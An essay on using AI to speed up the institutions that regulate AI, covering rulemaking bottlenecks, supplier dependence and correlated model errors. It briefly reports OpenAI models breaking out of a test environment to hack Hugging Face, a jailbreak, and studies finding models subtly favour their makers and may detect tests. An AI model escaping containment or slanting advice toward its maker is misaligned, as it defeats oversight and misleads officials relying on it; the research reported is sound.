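# Using AI to speed up the institutions that are meant to pace AI

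## Why institutions are asked to adapt faster to AI

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. Legal scholars wrote about it well before the current wave of AI, often with biotechnology, nanotechnology and the internet in mind. Legislatures deadlock, regulatory agencies add procedures until new rules take a long time to make, and courts can take years to decide a single case. As a result, some activities stay under rules written for an older technology, and others have no meaningful oversight.

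There are now examples of both in AI. Satariano and Kang traced the history of the European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on the technology, in a September 2026 New York Times report (carried by The Indian Express as *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*). The European Commission proposed the Act in early 2021, about 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lawmakers revised it to cover general-purpose systems and adopted it in 2024. Two years later, the EU had delayed some of the Act's most consequential rules, and the Commission office responsible for carrying out many of them had only about 40 people in its AI safety unit. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Act generally exempts tests done before a model's release in Europe, so it was unclear whether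 it covered the breach.

The United States has no comparable law. Two members of the House of Representatives, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, drafted a bill on safety testing in April 2026, after the AI company Anthropic warned that its model Mythos was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. Five months later, the bill was still not close to a vote. Some members wanted to wait until after the November elections, and others did not want to restrain an industry that President Trump wanted to keep unregulated. The details also went through several revisions amid heavy lobbying.

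### The mismatch of speeds

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. In four years, he writes, AI models have gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If capability keeps rising with computing power for another year or two, he expects systems that amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Congress can take several years to act, so the whole change could happen while one bill is pending.

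Amodei grants that governments are often slow for good reason, since they hold grave powers and should not use them hastily. He also explains that legislating early was difficult because of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people cannot foresee a technology's effects well until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic concluded in 2023 and 2024 that a detailed law would probably aim at the wrong risks, and it supported disclosure requirements for AI developers instead. It had learned from its own voluntary safety policy that a fixed list of requirements can omit some of the biggest risks while requirements that matter little take up nearly all the effort. A company can amend such a list far more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for mandatory testing by third parties and for a government power to block dangerous models, and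 he worries that current policy efforts are at least a year behind.

Amodei, however, wants governments both to impose safeguards on AI sooner and to approve what AI helps to produce sooner, above all medicines. A drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process, and he expects a surge of new candidates to overload it. "Faster" regulation could therefore mean quicker restrictions or quicker approvals, and Amodei runs a company with a stake in both.

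The usual measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It gives models tasks that people have also done and grades each task by how long they took. On METR's original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In a separate study, METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

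Taken at face value, a doubling every four months means nine doublings, or an increase by a factor of about 500, in the roughly three years the EU took to get from proposing the AI Act to adopting it. If the EU had legislated twice as fast, the increase would still have been more than 20-fold. A shorter procedure narrows the gap but doesn't close it unless the technology also slows down or the institution can revise its rules as it goes.

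*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the chart to include the uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Ramez Naam raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier than a benchmark and AI completes much shorter tasks than the chart implies.

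METR has moved towards testing models on messier work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest results in November, and Newsroom America highlighted the contrast between coding and judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses matter more for government than the headline trend does, because many of a regulator's decisions can't be checked automatically.

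### The proposal

One response to a gap in speed is *pacing*, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance or companies deploy them. Amodei called for it in September 2026 with support from the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* (2026). At the end of November, Anthropic said it was delaying its next model, according to Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* (2026). The other response is to raise *adaptation speed*, which is how quickly an institution notices a change, decides on a response and puts it into effect. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues for working on adaptation as a complement to restriction. Controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and it also blocks good uses along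 with harmful ones.

The proposal is that institutions should use AI themselves to adapt faster. In practice this mostly means language models, which are AI systems trained on text to write, summarise and answer questions. A US agency could use one during notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which it publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and issues a final rule with its reasons. The US Transportation Department, for instance, has used Google's Gemini to help with drafting.

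Advocates often add two legal devices that predate AI. In a regulatory sandbox, firms test a product under a regulator's supervision while the regulator relaxes or clarifies some rules for a limited time, in the hope that officials learn how the product behaves before they write permanent rules. A sunset clause ends a law or rule on a set date unless the legislature or agency renews it, so that an outdated rule about a fast-moving technology does not stay in force indefinitely by default.

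In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation, make the most far-reaching argument for starting now. They think AI able to do research will likely compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Human thought, human learning and fixed institutional calendars would not speed up to match. They argue that, for an institution, faster technology is like a shorter day, and ask the reader to imagine the technological change of 1925 to 2025 with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

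Their small example of a rigid calendar is the US Food and Drug Administration's key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine during the COVID-19 pandemic. The agency held it almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead, a notice period that AI analysis can't shorten.

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building AI tools for collective decisions before the acceleration arrives: assistants that check claims in real time, forecasting systems, policy advisers, and tutors that keep politicians informed. They also want governments to remove obstacles to using such tools, including procurement restrictions and unresolved worries about data privacy, because a head start of even a few months could be very valuable later. Even with superintelligent advisers, they expect human brains and institutional schedules to still slow decisions,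 and they note that officials already choose advisers partly for loyalty and might follow only the AI advice they like. Many people reject the forecast of how large the acceleration will be, but the point about asymmetry doesn't depend on it, since it applies to any speed-up that leaves the human part of a decision as slow as before.

Forethought's other contribution, *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), concerns the US federal government. It found the government well behind the private sector, where job listings were four times as likely to involve AI, and found federal use heavily concentrated in the Department of Defense. Those figures are more than a year old, but Vaintrob's reasoning about lag does not depend on them. If AI improves at an increasing rate, a government that stays a fixed number of months behind falls further and further behind in capability. She fears that such a government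 could not respond to AI-driven emergencies or supervise companies that use AI to lobby and to evade oversight. Agencies that put off adoption might also adopt AI in a rush after a crisis, with less testing and less bargaining power with suppliers. The tools she has in mind include legislative platforms that gather information from many stakeholders, flag contradictory regulations and check draft laws against existing statutes.

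Vaintrob devotes about half of her case to the risks of government AI adoption. People who control a government's AI systems could steer its decisions or gain access to sensitive data. Reliance on AI could weaken oversight of the companies that supply it, and agencies might trade reliability for efficiency where they should not. Other countries could see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own. Government demand would also probably draw more investment into AI development, which could leave society less time to prepare for the most dangerous systems. She prefers measures that help with both speed and safety, such as hiring technical staff, putting government data in order and separating low-risk uses from high-risk ones. She does not think it is useful to ask whether adoption should be faster or slower, because nobody can set the rate across the whole government.

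A third group of advocates wants more than new tools. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, a summer 2026 essay in Noema magazine, Weyl, Evans and White complain that Amodei lists the areas of policy that need reimagining without examining what the work would involve. They argue that the more familiar effort to make AI fit human values is only half of what is needed. The other half, which they call "reverse alignment", is redesigning institutions, norms and skills so that societies can absorb AI safely. Weyl and White work at Microsoft Research and Evans has a post at Google, so this essay also comes partly from inside the industry.

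Weyl and colleagues are wary of speed for its own sake. Building a legal case takes work, and a government can run only so many investigations at once. These limits have protected people by screening out meritless or vindictive uses of state power. AI removes these limits, and the executive gains most because it already runs enforcement. Weyl and colleagues would therefore give legislatures more analytical capacity of their own, like that which Congress lost when it defunded its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. They also want permanent audit trails for AI-assisted decisions and public legal models that citizens could use to contest those decisions at comparable speed.

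The essay's opening example supports its argument in a way the text doesn't make explicit. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, the company disabled both models for every customer within hours. Executive branches can already move fast, and the slow parts of government are mostly those where many people have to agree.

### The view that there is time

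The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the urgency. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish AI methods, such as a more capable model, from the products companies build with them and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but adoption takes time because people have to change their habits and organisations their structure. Factories saw little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until their owners rebuilt the layout around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

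On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, the pacing problem partly limits itself, because slow institutions also limit how fast AI can change anything. METR's numbers do not refute this account, because they measure AI methods, and Narayanan and Kapoor hold that their argument would survive any acceleration in methods. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they tell readers who came to accept their thesis because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them that they may have misunderstood it.

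They expect risks to arise mainly from deployment, not development, so serious harm from a model that hardly anyone had adopted would be stronger evidence against their view. The Hugging Face breach came from models being tested. One incident does not overturn a forecast that spans decades, but slow diffusion gives regulators no extra time to respond to such an event.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against governments moving too slowly on AI. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they say private companies may then end up performing basic public functions with less accountability. But they also say hasty adoption cost New York City's government trust when its chatbot told businesses to break the law. They favour resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb shocks and limit the damage, and consider many of its tools remedies for the pacing problem.

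### The circularity worry

Another worry, circularity, is that if the proposal works, people will take AI-assisted adaptation as grounds for faster AI progress, even though institutions' judgment and legitimacy have not improved. An institution has legitimacy when people have reason to accept its decisions as rightfully made, even if they disagree with them. For example, an agency might start to sort comments and draft rules in weeks. Companies and politicians then cite its speed as evidence that society can cope, AI development accelerates, and the agency needs still more AI to keep up. In Vaintrob's point about investment, the acceleration comes from government demand for AI, whereas here it comes from the argument that society can cope. Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026) come close to making that argument in *The Moral Check*, where they propose oversight that runs at the speed of deployment,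 with gates that can halt a release, and compare such controls to the brakes that make high speed survivable.

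## Where the time goes in making a rule

An agency can't tell how much time AI would save until it knows which parts of its work are slow, and many agencies keep poor records of how long each part takes. For *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), auditors at the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, asked four US regulators how long the stages of their rules took and how much staff time they used. The regulators supplied little data on either. A Transportation Department official told the auditors that knowing where the time goes is critically important for redesigning the process. The department's Federal Aviation Administration had tried to log staff hours on rulemaking, but its officials found the numbers unreliable.

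The auditors reconstructed the history of 16 rules issued between 2006 and 2008. The rules took just over four years on average from start to final publication. The Securities and Exchange Commission took about one year per rule, the Transportation Department three, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) five and a half, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seven. The sample is too small to represent the whole government, and the figures are old. The auditors found that a rule's complexity or size did not explain most of the variation, and some lesser rules took as long as major ones. Rules with a legal deadline or a manager's backing could move quickly, while others sat idle because staff had turned to other work, a delay that faster drafting does not shorten.

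Pahlka (2024), a former US deputy chief technology officer, warned in her Senate testimony, *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience*, that agencies may buy AI tools without understanding the problem they want to solve. For rulemaking, understanding the problem means separating three causes of delay: work somebody has to do, finished work waiting for somebody's attention, and waiting periods the law imposes so that people can respond.

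### From first warning to compliance

Before a US agency can require companies to report serious failures of their AI systems, officials have to notice the failures, gather enough information to decide whether a rule is needed, and persuade managers to approve the project. Officials told GAO that this early stage has no set length and is sometimes a major part of the rulemaking process. Two EPA drinking-water rules relied on the work of an expert panel that met years before the agency proposed them. AI might shorten the search for problems. A House bill described in FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review* (2026) would have the White House budget office search existing rules every year for outdated ones, and agencies would decide what to do about them. That search would find old rules to remove rather than new hazards.

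Next, economists, lawyers and technical staff analyze the rule, estimating its costs and benefits, its effect on small businesses and the paperwork it will create. AI could do some of this work, but so far it has done little of it at the EPA, where many current uses are everyday tasks such as scheduling and comparing documents, according to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026). The agency then drafts the rule and a preamble that explains its reasons. For most of the 16 rules GAO studied, the time before the proposal was at least as long as the time between the proposal and the final rule. GAO could not divide that first period into stages, so its data don't show what share of it was drafting.

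The draft then goes through internal clearance, where it passes from one office to the next for approval and spends much of the time waiting. If the rule is significant, the agency also sends it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of the White House budget office that reviews regulations. OIRA generally has 90 days. ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, puts the average review at 50 days between 1994 and 2011, although in June 2013 some rules had been at OIRA for more than a year. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) compared OIRA's reviews with the total time agencies spent on economically significant rules in five selected years. Formal review took between 3% and 9% of the total, and 5.8% on average. This rough calculation leaves out informal talks between OIRA and the agency before formal review begins, but it suggests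 that OIRA review, the best-known queue in US rulemaking, is usually not the main bottleneck. The review also changes rules. GAO found that it led to changes in 10 of the 12 rules GAO examined, including changes to the regulatory text in five.

After review, the agency publishes the proposal and takes comments. It must read and answer the comments, revise the rule, and repeat the clearance and the OIRA review before it publishes the final version. A major rule normally waits another 60 days before taking effect, so that Congress can consider it. The Department of Health and Human Services has sometimes counted the 60 days from when the Federal Register first displayed a rule for public inspection, before official publication, and GAO found that this left Congress with less time.

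Opponents may then sue, and a court can suspend the rule or strike it down. Companies also need time to comply, in this case by building a system for detecting and reporting failures. The EU delayed parts of its AI Act at this last stage, after legislators had passed it.

The FDA took about six years to propose its rule on dietary supplements, one of the 16 rules GAO studied, and then more than four years to issue the final version.

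### The bottleneck arithmetic

The table shows a hypothetical rule that takes 36 months to make. Its figures are invented, but those for White House review and the final delay are close to the real times above.

| Stage | Months | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and decision to act | 3 | Work, and waiting for managers |
| Analysis | 6 | Work |
| Drafting | 9 | Work |
| Internal clearance | 5 | Queue |
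| White House review (two rounds) | 3 | Work and queue |
| Public comment | 2 | Legal waiting period |
| Answering comments and writing the final rule | 6 | Work |
| Delay before the rule takes effect | 2 | Legal waiting period |

If AI makes drafting ten times faster, the nine months shrink to 0.9 and the total falls from 36 months to 27.9, a speed-up of 1.29 (36 divided by 27.9). Instant drafting would bring the total down to 27 months, a speed-up of only 1.33. In general, if a stage takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *k* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*) times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. However large *k* gets, the speed-up stays below 1 / (1 − *p*).

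If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every four months, as METR estimates, it would still double about seven times during the shortened rulemaking, instead of nine.

A tenfold gain in drafting speed may be too generous an assumption, because somebody has to check the draft. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) argues that an agency must confirm for itself that a rule's reasoning is sound, and that this could take about as much human oversight and judgment as an ordinary rulemaking. If three of the nine months are checking that can't go any faster, the drafting stage takes 3.6 months, the whole process takes 30.6 months, and the overall speed-up is 1.18.

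In a more hopeful case, AI speeds up all the work on analysis, drafting and the final rule tenfold. Those three stages would shrink from 21 months to 2.1, and the total to 17.1, making the agency about twice as fast. That would be a large gain for a government, but the estimate assumes the queues stay as they are.

### When more drafts arrive

Faster drafting may not shorten the time it takes to make a rule, because an agency that drafts faster can also draft more, and the people who review its drafts may have no more time than before. Suppose an office can review ten drafts a month. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where drafts arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average draft spends 1 / (capacity − arrivals) months in the office. That is half a month if eight drafts arrive each month, and a full month if nine do. If twelve arrive each month, the backlog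 grows by two drafts a month, and after a year a new draft waits more than two months before anybody opens it.

Clearance and White House review take eight months in the illustrative rule. If extra drafts doubled that to 16 months, the total with tenfold faster drafting would be 35.9 months, and nearly all the time saved by faster drafting would be lost. To avoid this, reviewers could use AI too, the government could hire more reviewers, or agencies could send fewer, better drafts.

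OIRA already has reasons to expect more work. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* reported in July 2026 that the White House planned a record 702 deregulatory actions. Dozens of formerly independent agencies must also now coordinate their rules with OIRA. But the published counts give no sign so far that AI has sharply raised output. Leahey (2026), in *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed*, counted 234 final rules in October 2026, down from 275 in October 2024, and 139 proposed rules, up from 126. These counts don't measure how long each rule took or how many drafts were waiting.

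Reviewers can also clear a queue by spending less time on each draft. In October 2025, OIRA set presumptive limits of 28 days for reviewing deregulatory actions and 14 days for repeals of rules that are unlawful on their face, according to Epstein Becker Green's *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation*. Cutting two reviews from the historical average of 50 days each to 28 would save 44 days, about 4% of the time for a rule that takes 36 months. The limits cover only deregulation, so they wouldn't speed up the new rule on reporting AI failures.

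Courts have queues too, and agencies can't make judges rule faster. The same memo encouraged agencies to skip public comment on some repeals, and National Law Review expects the memo's faster, narrower procedures to lead to more lawsuits. An agency that finishes its work weeks sooner might therefore spend months longer in court.

### A delay that AI leaves in place

The Paperwork Reduction Act covers most cases in which a federal agency asks ten or more people, companies or other bodies the same questions. If the agency in the example wanted to survey companies about AI failures before deciding on a rule, it would normally need clearance under the Act first. It would publish its plan and take comments for 60 days. It would then submit the plan to the White House budget office, which has 60 days to decide, and the public could comment again for 30 of those days. The two 60-day periods alone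 take about four months.

OIRA's *A guide to the Paperwork Reduction Act* says most agencies estimate six to nine months for the whole clearance process. A language model could write the survey and its supporting documents in an afternoon, but the agency would still have to wait out the comment periods. The time also depends on how many requests are already in process, according to the Mine Safety and Health Administration's *How long does a PRA clearance take?*

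The Act's comment periods let people object to pointless or burdensome forms, but few do. Mechanick (2025), in *How to Fix the Paperwork Reduction Act*, cites a government estimate that only about 7% of the 60-day notices drew any comment, and a later study that found comments on 8.7% of active collections. Mechanick, who used to work at OIRA, wants Congress to replace the two periods with a single 30-day period. He would keep the review, which has done good in a minority of cases. For example, OIRA noticed that 95% of one type of truck inspection report came from drivers who had found nothing wrong, and the regulator then stopped requiring reports when there was no defect.

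Some of the delay comes from agencies' caution. Mechanick says internal approvals often hold up a survey for longer than public comment does. Some officials kept putting usability tests of forms and websites through the full process for years after the White House budget office said most were exempt. Pahlka described a similar mistake in the Defense Department's GPS programme, where a team could not release software because officials wrongly believed that a law required the component that was breaking it. Agencies should check the law before accepting a delay as a legal requirement. They can also save time through better scheduling. According to OIRA's guide, staff can prepare the detailed request while the first comment period is running.

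When a proposed rule includes a survey or reporting duty, the comment periods for the two run at the same time, so the Act adds less time than it does when an agency is still trying to find out whether it needs a rule.

Congress can let agencies wait less in urgent cases, and sometimes it has. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies issued 55 major rules by expedited routes, according to GAO, and relied on a legal exception for good cause for 41 of them. An agency can also issue an interim final rule before it takes comments. The law made this speed possible, but the drawback was that people could object only after the rule was out.

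### What to measure

An agency can measure how quickly it adapts by the time from the first good evidence of a problem to a rule that is in force and has survived any challenge. This is a better way to judge its AI tools than how quickly they produce a draft, which mostly reflects writing speed. For a rule that companies must act on, the agency should also record when most of them comply.

Courts can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which sends the agency back towards the start. This can happen if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its evidence. A language model can introduce such errors by inventing a fact or misreading a long document. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute warned that agencies relying too heavily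 on AI to cut regulations could face more judicial scrutiny instead of cutting more rules, because a judge may be unable to see how the system reached its result.

Faster drafting could save no time overall if it makes rules more likely to fail in court. Suppose a rule takes 36 months to make and has an 80% chance of surviving in court, and the agency starts over after each defeat with the same odds. Leaving out the time in court, the expected time to a rule that lasts is 36 / 0.8, or 45 months. If faster drafting cuts each attempt to 27.9 months but lowers the chance of survival to 62%, the expected time is still 45 months. Counting the time in court would make the faster agency slower overall, because it loses more often.

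An agency that starts counting on the day it formally opens a rulemaking leaves out the months or years before anybody acted, when it may have been slowest. It should also count rules that it abandoned or lost in court, since an average over only the successful rules would hide the failures. It could, for example, report what share of all the problems it identified in a given year had a working rule three and five years later.

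Publication is also a poor endpoint for timing a rule, because when the White House changes party, the new administration usually asks agencies to delay recent rules while it reconsiders them. This can affect many rules, since the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations published about 2.5 times as many economically significant rules in their final months as at other times (GAO, *Federal Rulemaking*, 2018).

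The fuller measure takes years to produce a result. A regulator that buys a drafting tool in 2026 might not know until 2030 whether its rules last. In the meantime, it can record when each rule enters and leaves each stage, and how long the rule waits there before anyone starts work on it. Those records would at least show whether the tool had shortened the process or only lengthened the queue for the next stage.

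## Buying the tools from the companies being regulated

An agency that wants a language model to help it write rules about AI will probably rent one from a company that those rules would cover. The same overlap occurs in other fields. The US Transportation Department has used Google's Gemini for drafting and oversees the safety of self-driving cars from Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google.

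Renting a commercial model gives an agency the most capable systems without having to buy the computers that run them. But the supplier sets the terms of use, decides when to retire a version and can shut off access. The agency also sends its documents to machines run by the supplier or a cloud company, so the government has to vet those machines before staff can use them for sensitive material.

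The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so an agency can download the model and run it itself. Nobody can withdraw the downloaded copy, drafts stay inside the agency, and staff can keep using the same version for years. But the agency pays for hardware, needs people to maintain and secure the system, and usually gets a weaker model than the best commercial ones. It is also still using a company's product, and the model keeps any slant from its training. Meta, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have released open-weight models.

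A government could instead train its own model and choose the training data and the rules of behaviour. This would give it the most independence, but it would have to compete with AI companies for engineers and computing power, and its model would probably be less capable than theirs. An agency can also combine these options, for example by renting a model for public documents and running an open-weight one for confidential drafts.

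### The one-dollar agreements

In the United States, low prices have pushed agencies towards renting AI tools. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the government, made discount agreements under the name OneGov. In August 2025, OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI's ChatGPT*. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1 the same month, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026). Google charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini.

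By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for the AI offers, giving about 3.4 million people access to the tools. Birgit Smeltzer, the GSA official who reported those figures, also said prices would "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*.

Two of the three suppliers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have since moved to charging agencies by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. OpenAI gives governments a 50% discount until the end of 2028, and Anthropic announced a 40% discount in October 2026. Google has kept its $0.47 price until 28 February 2027, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. The analyst firm Gartner warned in FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that per-token costs are hard to predict. A regulator's bill would rise with the number of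 public comments it had to process, which it doesn't control.

A single buyer can get better terms than dozens of agencies negotiating separately, as the chief information officer of the Medicare and Medicaid agency argued in FedScoop's *GSA's OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. But central deals also steer agencies to the same few suppliers. While a tool is almost free, staff build habits and software around it, and by the time the price goes up, switching costs the agency more than a new licence.

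### When access disappears

In February 2026, federal agencies found out how much they depended on one supplier. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which had given Claude to all its staff in December, switched it off.

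FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reviewed the AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which is almost certainly an undercount. Agencies with alternatives coped well. About 100 Treasury engineers moved to coding tools from OpenAI and Google without much trouble. The State Department had built its internal chatbot to work with several models. According to NDTV Profit's *US State Department Turns To OpenAI Chatbot* (2026), it switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, although that model was almost a year old. Two NASA chatbots had no obvious replacement. HHS disabled Claude before asking its divisions to work out what depended on it.

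The courts were too slow to help. On 27 August, exactly six months after the ban, a federal judge in California found the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). An agency that had followed the phase-out would have replaced Claude by then. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate Pentagon exclusion by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulating the product, whatever the company's motive. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, arguing that this interpretation could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

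The second loss of access affected customers outside government too. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

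The letter gave no specific reasons. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company said the technique it had seen exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find too. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

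Anthropic's other models kept working, so customers could use those instead. But a European regulator that had built its analysis of AI incidents on Fable 5 would have lost the model for almost three weeks because of a decision in Washington. Government orders caused both the February and June losses, so neither is a case of a company withdrawing a model to pressure its regulator.

### Many agencies, one mistake

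Agencies that use the same model may make the same errors. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a scoring system can look like the best choice to each organisation but leave society worse off if they all adopt it, because their mistakes coincide. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) builds on that result. In rulemaking, the danger is greatest where one office is supposed to catch another's errors. If the White House reviewed a rule with the same model the agency had used to draft it, the review could miss the draft's errors.

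If *n* advisers make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent advisers. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reported a correlation of about 0.68 between the forecasting errors of copies of the same model. At that correlation, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent working alone, a difference within the margin of error.

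Using different suppliers may help less than expected. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. At a correlation of 0.78, three suppliers would be worth about 1.2 independent ones. This probably exaggerates the problem. The study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any faulty reasoning. The models are also old, and they may have seen some of the answers in training.

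In tests, models from different providers chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites these tests and cautions that models can be less independent than the number of providers suggests. None of this work involved regulatory tasks. An agency could measure the overlap itself by planting errors in a few draft rules and counting how many are missed by both of two models from different providers.

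### Advice about the model's own maker

A regulator that buys a model from a company it regulates has a particular reason to care whether the model favours that company. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, used 25 question templates to ask 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories involving those companies. Other models scored how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and methods before the experiment, which made it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards.

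Finke and Casper measured how much more favourable a model became when a story concerned its own maker, adjusting for how friendly the model was in general and how bad the story was. On their scale, 0 means no favouritism, and 1 would mean that a model was entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. Models from xAI scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Finke and Casper found no clear effect for Google, Meta or Alibaba.

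One of Finke and Casper's questions was close to what a regulator might ask. They gave the model an article about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, and asked if this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. DeepSeek's newest model said no, and pointed out that OpenAI faced lawsuits for scraping copyrighted data. Finke and Casper chose this answer because it was unusually favourable to DeepSeek. For all four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest model was the least partial. The problem may be shrinking, or newer models may be better at recognising when they are being tested.

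Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a bias in *Value Leakage* that an official would struggle to notice. They asked models for research that would help someone choose between an interesting job and a better-paid, duller one, and varied the employers. Claude Fable 5 often cited a study about how workers can reshape their jobs, which makes the duller job look better. The study appeared in 50% of answers when the new offer came from Anthropic, but only 15% when the person was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The study is real and relevant, so an official who checked the citation would find nothing wrong.

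OpenAI's models showed no such bias on this question, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues caution against using their results to rank companies, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude.

Both studies detect bias by comparing how models treat different companies. This method would miss a bias shared by every model, such as one that favoured the AI industry as a whole by playing down the case for any new safety rule. To detect that, an agency would have to compare the models' advice with that of independent experts.

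Hiding the names can remove some of the bias. Betley and colleagues had coding agents pick the best of several answers, each labelled with the name of a different model, although a single model had written them all. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both favoured some labels over others, but the bias disappeared when the researchers told them to load only the questions and answers. A regulator could likewise remove company names from incident reports before a model sorts them, though the details might still identify the company.

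### Whether regulators go easy on a supplier

Vaintrob worries that relying on AI could weaken oversight of the companies that supply it. This is plausible, because a regulator that can't work without a company's model has a reason to avoid conflict with that company. Evidence is hard to find, because officials would rarely write down such a motive. Anil Chaudhry, the Transportation Department's senior AI adviser, has told government employees that "industry is your partner", according to FedScoop. He was talking about buying technology, but his department also has to enforce rules against some of the same companies.

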